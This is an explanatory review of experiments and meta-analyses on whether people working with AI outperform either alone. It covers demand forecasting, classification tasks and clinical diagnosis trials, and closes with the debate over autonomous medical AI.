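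| Person with both | The person saw both recommendations and the language model's written reasons | Person | 0.534 |
| Language model with guidance | The person could send written advice every four periods | Language model | 0.464 |

Each participant was due to play all three products, one in each of the three human arms. People who had both recommendations scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of two baselines (the person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm), a gain of 10.2%.

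The "human-only" group in this comparison already had an algorithm's advice, which is a realistic starting point for many companies. The result therefore shows complementarity between a language model and people who already use an algorithm. No arm tested people without a recommendation, so the result doesn't show how unaided people compare with either system. The algorithm was also fairly simple and assumed steady demand, so a company with better forecasting software might gain less.

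The average can also improve without anyone doing better than their best alternative. Suppose half the players would score 0.4 on their own and half 0.6, and the language model scores 0.5. If the weaker players copy the model and the stronger ones ignore it, the team average is 0.55, which is higher than both the players' solo average and the model's score. Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the team's score with the higher of each person's own score and the language model's. By this stricter measure, the average gain was clear only for the swimwear. The estimate for the trousers was too uncertain to show a gain, and the estimate for the blazer was slightly negative.

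They also estimated the smallest share of people who must have gained. If 70% of the comparison scores are at or below some level, but only 30% of the scores with both recommendations are that low, at least 40% of people must have improved. The largest gap was 60 percentage points for the swimwear, 30 for the blazer and 36 for the trousers. But each group had only about 20 people, and the largest gap between two groups that small will often be 10 or 20 points by chance, so the figures for the blazer and the trousers are weak evidence.

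Participants seem to have helped most when the situation departed from the algorithm's assumptions. In the trousers game, a quarter of orders never arrived. The algorithm kept counting them as on their way, so it ordered too little. The language model sometimes missed this too, and participants ordered more than it recommended. With the blazer, they ordered less than the language model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The language model had the same product descriptions, dates and delivery records as participants, so these gains didn't depend on private information. People and the language model made partly different mistakes with the same facts, as people and image-recognition networks had done with distorted photographs.

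Language models, like planners, can also mistake random variation for a real change. In a separate test without people, demand varied at random around 100 units. After one period of 145, the language model forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, on the grounds that demand had shifted to a higher level. Demand in the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Across the tests with steady demand, excluding those with lost orders, the algorithm scored 0.80 on its own and 0.77 when the language model could change the algorithm's orders.

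## What experiments on human-AI teams find on average

In the stock-ordering game, people who saw two machine recommendations did better than either machine alone. Seeing an AI's predictions for chest X-rays did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Meta-analyses of many such experiments find that, on average, people do better with an AI than without one, but the team does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

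### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well the human alone, the model alone and the team performed. Many experiments tested several conditions or scored people in several ways, so the 106 experiments produced 370 results. The tasks included classifying images, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision.

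The experiments used different units, such as accuracy, error and quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much scores vary from person to person), with a correction for small samples. Suppose people alone get 70% of cases right, people with an AI get 76.4%, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Then g is 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But g depends on how much people differ, so a two-point gap gives a g of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 10 points and 0.5 if it is four.

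| Team compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with an AI does better than about 74% of people without one.

A team can outscore both of its members on average and still score below the better member on each task, because the better member can change from task to task. Suppose people score 80 and the AI 60 on one task, the AI scores 80 and people 60 on another, and the team scores 78 on both. People and the AI each average 70, so the team beats both averages, but on each task it is two points behind the better member.

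Small experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when researchers publish successes but not failures. The 0.64 may therefore be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this problem for the −0.23, but that figure may be slightly too low for another reason. Its baseline is the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is often partly luck. This puts the team at a small disadvantage when its members are about equally good.

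The results also varied widely around the average of −0.23. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both members working alone in 140 of 315 results, or 44%. Across all the results, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. A bank or hospital therefore can't tell from the average whether its own team would do better than its best member alone.

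### Why it matters who is better alone

Human-AI teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

| Better alone | Results | Team against humans alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

(In the second row, both columns compare the team with humans alone, because the human is the better member. The two figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models of all 370 results. Analysing these 121 results on their own gives 0.39 for both.)

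People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the doctors from the earlier example, who are right in 70 of 100 cases, accept half of a model's correct advice and a tenth of its wrong advice when they disagree with it. The table shows how they would do with a good model and a poor one.

| Who would be right alone | Model right in 80 | Model right in 60 |
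|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 50 |
| Only the model | 20 | 10 |
| Only the doctors | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 20 |
| **Team** | **79** | **73** |
| Team minus the better member | −1 | +3 |

The doctors treat both models' advice the same way. They achieve complementarity only with the poor model, because they then have to beat their own 70 instead of the good model's 80. A hospital that chose its AI for complementarity would therefore choose the poor model, and its doctors would get six fewer cases right than with the good one.

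Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that skill also matters, since people who are good at a task may be better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People correctly identified 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

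Working with the model raised people's scores more on the hotel reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points), but only the bird team scored higher than both the people alone and the model alone. The bird result is also better evidence of good judgment, because people who accept good and bad advice at the same rate usually score between what they and the model would score alone, as the hotel team did.

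But the split is a correlation across studies. Nobody randomly assigned the strength of the AI across experiments, and the tasks on which people were better may have differed in other ways that helped the team. For example, results varied a great deal with the kind of data. The team's average effect relative to its better member was 0.07 for images and −1.08 for purely numerical data, where people may have had little to add to a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues tested such features one at a time, so their analysis can't separate the effect of whether the human or the AI was better from the effects of the task and the type of AI.

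Several heavily studied features made no detectable difference. Teams did worse than their better member by about the same amount whether the AI explained its answers (−0.25) or not (−0.21), and the average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Teams that saw the AI's confidence did somewhat better (−0.12) than teams that didn't (−0.29), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Deciding and creating

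In 336 of the 370 results, people made a decision by choosing from a set of options or giving a number. The teams' average compared with their better member was −0.27 (interval −0.44 to −0.10). In the other 34, people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, and the average was 0.19 (interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the interval for creation tasks includes zero, so teams may not have outperformed their better member on those tasks on average.

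The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), made a stronger claim, that teams were often better than either member at many creative tasks, such as summarising social media posts. Yet in an experiment by Lai and colleagues that the meta-analysis describes, people summarised posts better alone than when they could edit an AI's summaries. Summaries by people alone scored 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the team and 4.7 for the AI.

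Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit teams because people can supply the inspiration while an AI does routine work, such as filling in standard passages. A simpler explanation is that the AI systems of the time weren't very good at creating things. On these tasks the team beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better at them than the AI. If so, the advantage of creation tasks could shrink as AI improves.

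### What newer AI does to the result

Most of the AI in these experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Better AI could change the result in either direction. It will more often outperform the human, and in the 2024 data, teams tended to fall short when the AI was the better member. But teams did better with deep learning (−0.02) than with simpler models (−0.59), and the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for papers published in 2023. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected teams to be clearly ahead by now.

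*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself as new papers appear. Its October 26, 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the second average to −0.20. The interval around −0.35 overlaps the one from 2024, so the evidence doesn't show that teams have got worse.

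The second average comes from only 171 results because 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 could be used to compare people with and without it. Nearly nine in ten of the experiments therefore can't show whether the AI would have done better alone. The 54 may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

AI agents did almost all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. In a check of 30 papers at each step, a model from another developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Peer review takes time, so the experiments mostly tested older models than people use today.

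In the new data, people and AI working alone now perform about equally well on creation tasks, which weakens the case for treating those tasks as a special category. On decision tasks, AI alone was clearly better than people alone. Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

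Teams can still beat an AI that is better than the people in them, even though the average is negative. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others in conversation with a language model. Alone, they got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71% alone, and people working with it did better than that, gaining an estimated 24 percentage points over their unaided performance. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 39% alone but still raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve alone.

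For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues with reviews and law school questions, in which people saw the AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. The gains from having the AI came almost entirely from questions it got right, and people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question it got wrong. The original finding that teams did better than either people or the AI alone held up for the reviews, but for the law school questions it didn't hold up when generalised beyond the ones in the experiment.

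Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation explains the difference. That is plausible, since someone who doubts an answer can ask the model to check it. But the two experiments also used different people, questions and AI systems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. A chatbot's score on its own also depends on how the researchers word the question, so some of the team's gain may come from people wording it better. That would still be a real contribution by the person, though a company could copy it by improving its standard instructions to the model.

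### Health care

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in health care when they pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other in sequence. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes what appears to be the same review, and reports that teams rarely outperformed both members and that results depended on the clinician's expertise.

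*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians using language models. In studies that measured clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, the team didn't consistently beat the AI alone. Clinical documents were better overall with a language model's help, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%, with studies counting errors in different ways. Wang and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

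A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covered 140 studies published from January 2015 to October 2025, most of which reported benefits for teams. This is compatible with the other reviews because the studies defined effectiveness in different ways. They also usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### Outcome feedback

The poor average could partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In a typical one, a participant judges about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learns which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that people can't learn when to trust an AI under these conditions. Of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis, they found only ten in which participants received outcome feedback,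 meaning the correct answer after a case or group of cases. The table compares each team's performance with that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Outcome feedback | AI explained its answers | Results | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sometimes | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Yes | Sometimes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No | Always | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
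| Yes | Always | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Neither of the first two averages is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that teams did better with feedback than without it. When the AI explained its answers, that probability was 97%. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. They interpret this to mean that explanations help only when people can find out how reliable the explanations are. This fits the earlier finding that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive.

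None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference, such as their choice of tasks. Of the 98 results with feedback, 36 come from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. A team is more likely to outperform both its members when neither is far ahead of the other. Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could account for the pattern, and feedback was associated with better results in all 12 checks. But each check considered only one feature, and checking which member was better doesn't account for the size of the gap between them.

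The number of results with explanations is also uncertain. It is 172 in the reanalysis and 142 in the original meta-analysis, and that difference of 30 is larger than the 24 results behind the most encouraging average.

The benefit of feedback could be larger than these figures, because most studies averaged performance over the whole session, including early cases before people had learned anything. In three datasets that recorded each case, people learned to follow a better AI more closely, provided they had useful signals to learn from. Feedback can also backfire. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, seeing a model's mistakes made people less willing to use it.

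Workplaces seldom offer feedback as good as the laboratory's, where people in 94 of the 98 results learned the correct answer after every case. A demand planner sees the sales figures within weeks, but a probation officer may wait two years to learn whether someone is arrested. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. All 370 results come from laboratory or online experiments, so they can't show how much people learn about an AI from months of using it at work.

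### What participants were not told

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can't call people's decisions biased unless a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information in the experiment. That person would need to know the available choices, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the AI's predictions relate to the outcomes to identify the best one.

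One of their examples is an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. They lose 50 cents if they book a delayed flight or pass up a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose, to simplify, that the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of a delay is 80%, and people should follow the AI. If only a tenth are, the chance is about 31%, and they should book the flight. Participants who don't know how often flights are delayed have to guess, and the researchers may then describe a wrong guess as over-reliance.

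Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition to identify the best choice. Another four didn't include enough detail to tell. At least 25 of the 39 also judged participants by a different standard from the one that determined their pay. Someone paid a flat fee, for example, has no stated reason to treat a missed delay and a needless cancellation as equally serious.

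This weakens common explanations of the −0.23 average more than it weakens the average itself. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that people were more accurate with an AI than without it, even if participants weren't told how often each outcome occurs. Likewise, a measured gap between the team and the better of the human or AI alone is still a valid result for that experiment. But the gap doesn't show that people are bad at using AI, because many of them may have done about as well as the instructions allowed.

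The objection does make it harder to apply the average to real work. An AI trained on thousands of similar cases has learned how common each outcome is, while participants may have to guess, so withholding this information can widen the gap between them. An experienced loan officer knows roughly how often borrowers default and what a default costs the bank, and might do better against the AI than a participant in an online study. But experience can also mislead experts in an experiment. A radiologist used to screening, where cancer is rare, may misjudge a test set in which half the women have it. Hullman and colleagues don't estimate how much the average would change if every experiment gave people enough information. Their sample also overlaps only partly with the 74 papers in the meta-analysis, so, for both reasons, their figures can't be used to correct the −0.23.

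## Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

Several recent trials have measured how well doctors handle medical cases with and without a language model's help, and how well the model does alone. In the five compared here, the model alone scored highest and doctors without it scored lowest. Some people conclude that AI will soon give better care with no doctor involved, but many doctors disagree.

### Trials that report all three scores

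In a typical trial, researchers write up patients' histories, examinations and test results, then ask doctors to suggest diagnoses or next steps. They also give the model the same cases. Graders then compare the answers with the known diagnosis or a marking scheme.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises three of the trials. Goh and colleagues (2024) graded the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors on six cases, and Goh and colleagues (2025) graded 92 doctors' decisions about managing patients in five cases. Both trials used OpenAI's GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested 20 doctors and a Google model on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and counted an answer as right if its list of ten diagnoses included the correct one.

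*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 70 doctors used a customised GPT-4. Some saw its opinion before giving their own and others afterwards. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, with OpenAI's GPT-5. An answer counted as right if the participant's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

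The trials used different cases and scores, so their gains in percentage points aren't directly comparable. A better comparison is how much of the AI's lead over unaided doctors the team made up:

share of gap closed = (team − control) / (AI alone − control),

where the control is doctors without the AI. The share is 0% if the AI didn't help, 100% if the team matched the AI, and more than 100% if the team beat it.

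| Trial | AI | Score | Control | Team | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024 | GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh 2025 | GPT-4 | Management reasoning | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff 2025 | PaLM 2, adapted | Correct diagnosis in top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett 2025, AI's opinion second | GPT-4, customised | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
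| Everett 2025, AI's opinion first | GPT-4, customised | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Bentegeac 2026 | GPT-5 | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

On these averages, every team achieved augmentation and none achieved complementarity, but some of the differences are small. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between their teams and the AI alone. They report the AI's score, which is based on only 30 answers, as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. Using 87% would change the two shares to 58% and 83%.

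The highest and lowest shares are the least certain. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95% interval of −4 to 8 points for the gain in the 2024 trial, so the true share could be anything from below zero to about half. In the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, AI alone scored only 8 points higher than doctors without AI. If doctors with AI had scored 2 points lower and AI alone 2 points higher, the share would have been 53% instead of 91%.

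Doctors can close about half of the gap without any skill at telling good advice from bad. In the earlier four-cell calculation, doctors who accept the same share of good and bad advice close exactly that share of the gap, so a doctor who tossed a coin at every disagreement would close half of it on average.

Newer models have replaced all the models in the table. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came out in 2023, and GPT-5 in 2025. In a later set of experiments by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors, but the researchers didn't test doctors and o1 together.

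### Why some teams gained more than others

The first trial by Goh and colleagues is easy to compare with the one by Everett and colleagues because both used the same written cases, the same 19-point marking scheme and versions of the same model. The solo scores were also almost identical, at 74% and 75% for doctors and 92% and 90% for the AI. But doctors working with the AI scored 76% in Goh's trial and 82% or 85% in Everett's.

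The main difference was how doctors worked with the model. One explanation for the disappointing result in 2024 was that doctors had little skill or experience in writing prompts, the instructions a user gives a model. Everett and colleagues made that skill mostly unnecessary. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the model, which then gave its own list of diagnoses and recommended steps. When the model also had the doctor's answers, it showed where the two sets of answers agreed and disagreed and commented on both.

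This comparison is good evidence that the interface matters, but it isn't proof, because the two trials recruited different doctors. Those in the later trial may have been more used to AI, since 42% of the group that saw the AI's opinion second already used generative AI frequently.

The order of the opinions may also matter. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall than those who saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient most directly, and that difference was statistically significant.

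Asking the doctor first is supposed to give the team two independent opinions. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. If so, the two opinions were not fully independent, and a model adds less when it repeats a doctor's errors. The AI still did more good than harm in this group, whose scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

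Bentegeac and colleagues recorded each doctor's answer before and after the AI's suggestion, so their trial shows where the rest of the gap came from. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected their answers in 85 of these, so *a*, the share of good advice they accepted, was 48%. They changed only one of 69 right answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion.

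The published percentages imply about 270 answers in the AI group, a quarter of them right at first. The 69 therefore seem to include right answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so *b*, the share of right answers that doctors gave up for wrong advice, was probably higher than 1 in 69. Even if GPT-5 was wrong in only half of those cases, *b* was only about 3%. These doctors lost accuracy almost entirely by rejecting good advice, whereas the mammogram readers described earlier often followed bad advice. To match GPT-5's 77.1%, the doctors in the AI group would have had to accept nearly 80% of its correct suggestions. Accepting all of them would have raised their accuracy to about 90%.

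Scoring a list of three makes it easier to keep *b* low, because a doctor with a free place on the list can add the AI's suggestion without removing anything. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the doctor's first choice was also correct more often with the AI (51.5% of cases) than in the control group (33.0%).

Bentegeac and colleagues also give too little attention to how doctors in the AI group performed before they saw any suggestion. These doctors were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. The AI group was somewhat less experienced, and chance may explain part of the difference. But doctors who know a suggestion is coming may also try less hard on their first answer. Comparing their answers before and after the suggestion would then exaggerate the benefit of the AI, so comparing the AI group with the separate control group gives a fairer estimate.

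Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The gain was much larger than in the other trials, but a comparison of two groups can't show how much of it came from the course.

Training doesn't protect doctors from wrong advice either. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes another trial by Qazi and colleagues, in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Half then had access to accurate AI suggestions for six cases. The other half had access to suggestions for the same cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of them. One of these gave the wrong nerve disease and cited a test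 result that wasn't in the case. The doctors with accurate suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with some wrong ones averaged 73.3%.

### Certified software that saved time

A 2026 trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model designed for medical use, with safeguards against invented answers. It received EU certification in March 2025, and doctors in the European Union can already buy it. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Knitza and colleagues asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three published cases of rheumatic disease. Doctors without the software could use any reference source except a language model, according to the trial's registry entry in Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

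Doctors using the AI software Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, and doctors using ordinary sources did so in 35.0%. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that both groups had started lower, at 22.2% and 23.3%. So the software helped doctors, but no more than ordinary sources did. It was faster, though, taking an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

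Prof. Valmed alone also got 33.3% of the cases right, slightly less than the control group, so this wasn't another case of doctors wasting good advice. On a looser measure, whether any of three suggested diagnoses was correct, the doctors with the software scored 49.2%, the software alone 47.6% and the control group 39.2%. That pattern would be complementarity, but the difference between the two groups of doctors wasn't statistically significant. With only three cases, a different choice of diseases could also have changed the result.

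The doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On average, they were 39% confident and 22% accurate before using Prof. Valmed, and 57% confident and 33% accurate afterwards. The control group showed the same pattern. Over 80% of the doctors who had used the software said they would use it again. That may be sensible if it saves them almost two minutes without making them less accurate.

The time saving also might not carry over to a conversation with a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

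### The case for AI without a doctor

In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* objected that Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and that his son Neal runs an AI health company. Those interests are a good reason to check the argument closely but don't show that it is wrong.

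Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose their skills. They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who steps in to correct its errors will probably make care worse. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that they think AI will be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

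The five trials fit their claim about teams, as does the earlier finding that teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the people in them. But this is only a tendency. The people in Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, for example, did better with GPT-4o than it did alone. The trials with doctors also tested only one kind of team, in which a doctor considers the AI's advice on every case and makes the final decision. If doctors do worse than the AI mainly because they reject good advice, as in the nephrology trial, a different interface or more experience with the AI might help.

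The evidence that AI is already better at the tasks is weaker than the five trials suggest. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those comparisons presumably involved models older than the ones Emanuel and colleagues have in mind, so the 33% may be out of date, but the models' age is a weaker reason to discount the effect of realism.

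The experiments by Brodeur and colleagues suggest how much a model's lead over doctors could shrink on real cases. On written cases, o1 led doctors by 23 points in diagnostic reasoning and by 55 points in management. When asked for a second opinion on 76 real emergency department cases, o1 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for doctors, a lead of about 12 points. The experiments used different measures, so realism may not account for the whole change.

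### Who collects the facts

Robert Wachter, a doctor whose book *A Giant Leap* had argued that the best care would come from doctors aided by AI, answered the essay in August. Emanuel and Baker-Butler then replied to him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), which he published with his own introduction. Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But he objects that real patients don't arrive with such a set, and usually don't know which details matter.

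Wachter's evidence is an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which lay people consulted a chatbot about a medical case. The AI was substantially worse at diagnosis when they described the case to it than when it received the written case directly. The users reduced the team's accuracy before the model had produced any answer. Unlike a parole model, which gets its facts from a file, a chatbot depends on what its user thinks to type.

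Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants weren't ill and were passing on someone else's case. Someone who read that the patient had the worst headache of his life might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", whereas the patient would have conveyed how severe it was. This is a fair criticism, and the study may exaggerate how badly real patients would do. But it only partly answers Wachter, because a patient may not know that he should mention a stiff neck unless someone asks, even if he can describe how much his head hurts.

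An AI can also question patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of AMIE, a Google system designed for medical conversations. Specialists favourably rated how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors. For medication history, the figures were 68% and 45%. However, the patients in that study were actors. The doctors also had to consult by text chat, which they weren't used to, so the comparison probably understates how well they normally question patients.

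In the simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, and the doctors decided what to ask. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of cases when they had the AI assistant, compared with 62.3% when they had neither the assistant nor any reference source. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still did so 38.8% of the time, because a misleading case can lead a doctor and an AI to the same mistake. Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

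### Real visits to an online clinic

Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely most on a study of real patients by Zeltzer and colleagues (2025). It covered 461 visits to an online urgent care service where an AI made by the company K Health questioned each patient by text chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment before the doctor's appointment. Medical experts later rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' final recommendations as optimal in 67.1%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that AI alone can do better than a doctor who has its advice, even when it has to collect the facts itself.

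According to the doctor Arman Shahriar, writing in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the study's researchers started with 1,023 visits and kept the 733 for common complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. They then dropped 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI wasn't confident enough, and 45 in which the patient hadn't seen a physician. The AI therefore had no score for about a fifth of the visits for common complaints with complete records. If the AI worked alone, someone else would have to treat those patients. The researchers didn't exclude visits in which the doctors were unsure.

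The graders also knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health sponsored the study, eight of its employees co-wrote the paper, and it took part in the grading. Even a conscientious grader may be more lenient when she knows whose work it is, and these cases left room for judgment. In 114 of the 199 visits in which the AI and the doctor differed, the first two graders disagreed so widely that a third had to join them.

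Another problem with using the study as evidence against teams is that, as Ba Srada and colleagues note, it isn't known whether the doctors looked at the AI's recommendations. Their 67.1% is the score of doctors alone if none of them looked, but a mixture of doctor-alone and team performance if some did. The study also had no group of doctors without access to the AI, so it can't show whether the AI's advice raised or lowered their scores.

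The study is still useful evidence that an AI can question real patients with simple complaints and come up with a sensible plan. The AI and the doctors also made different kinds of errors, which an overall score doesn't show. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while the doctors were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. Graders preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's in 11.3%, so choosing the better one at each visit would have produced better recommendations than relying on either alone.

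### What written cases leave untested

Written cases test whether a doctor or a model can reach a good answer from facts that someone else has selected. That is part of medical work, and the trials leave little doubt that language models are good at it. But nobody treats the patient in a written case, so these trials can't show what would have happened to the patient.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that medicine has made this mistake before. For decades, hospitals have measured whether staff carry out steps associated with good care, and have often found that improving those measures did little for patients. Ranji's example for AI is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. A language model that supported clinicians' decisions improved how they recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often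 treatment failed, which was the trial's main outcome.

The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, so it provides no direct evidence about AI alone. It does show why better scores for diagnoses or treatment plans aren't enough to establish better care. Scores are also a limited guide to safety. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a study of 31 language models on 100 real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice. A model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and the models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

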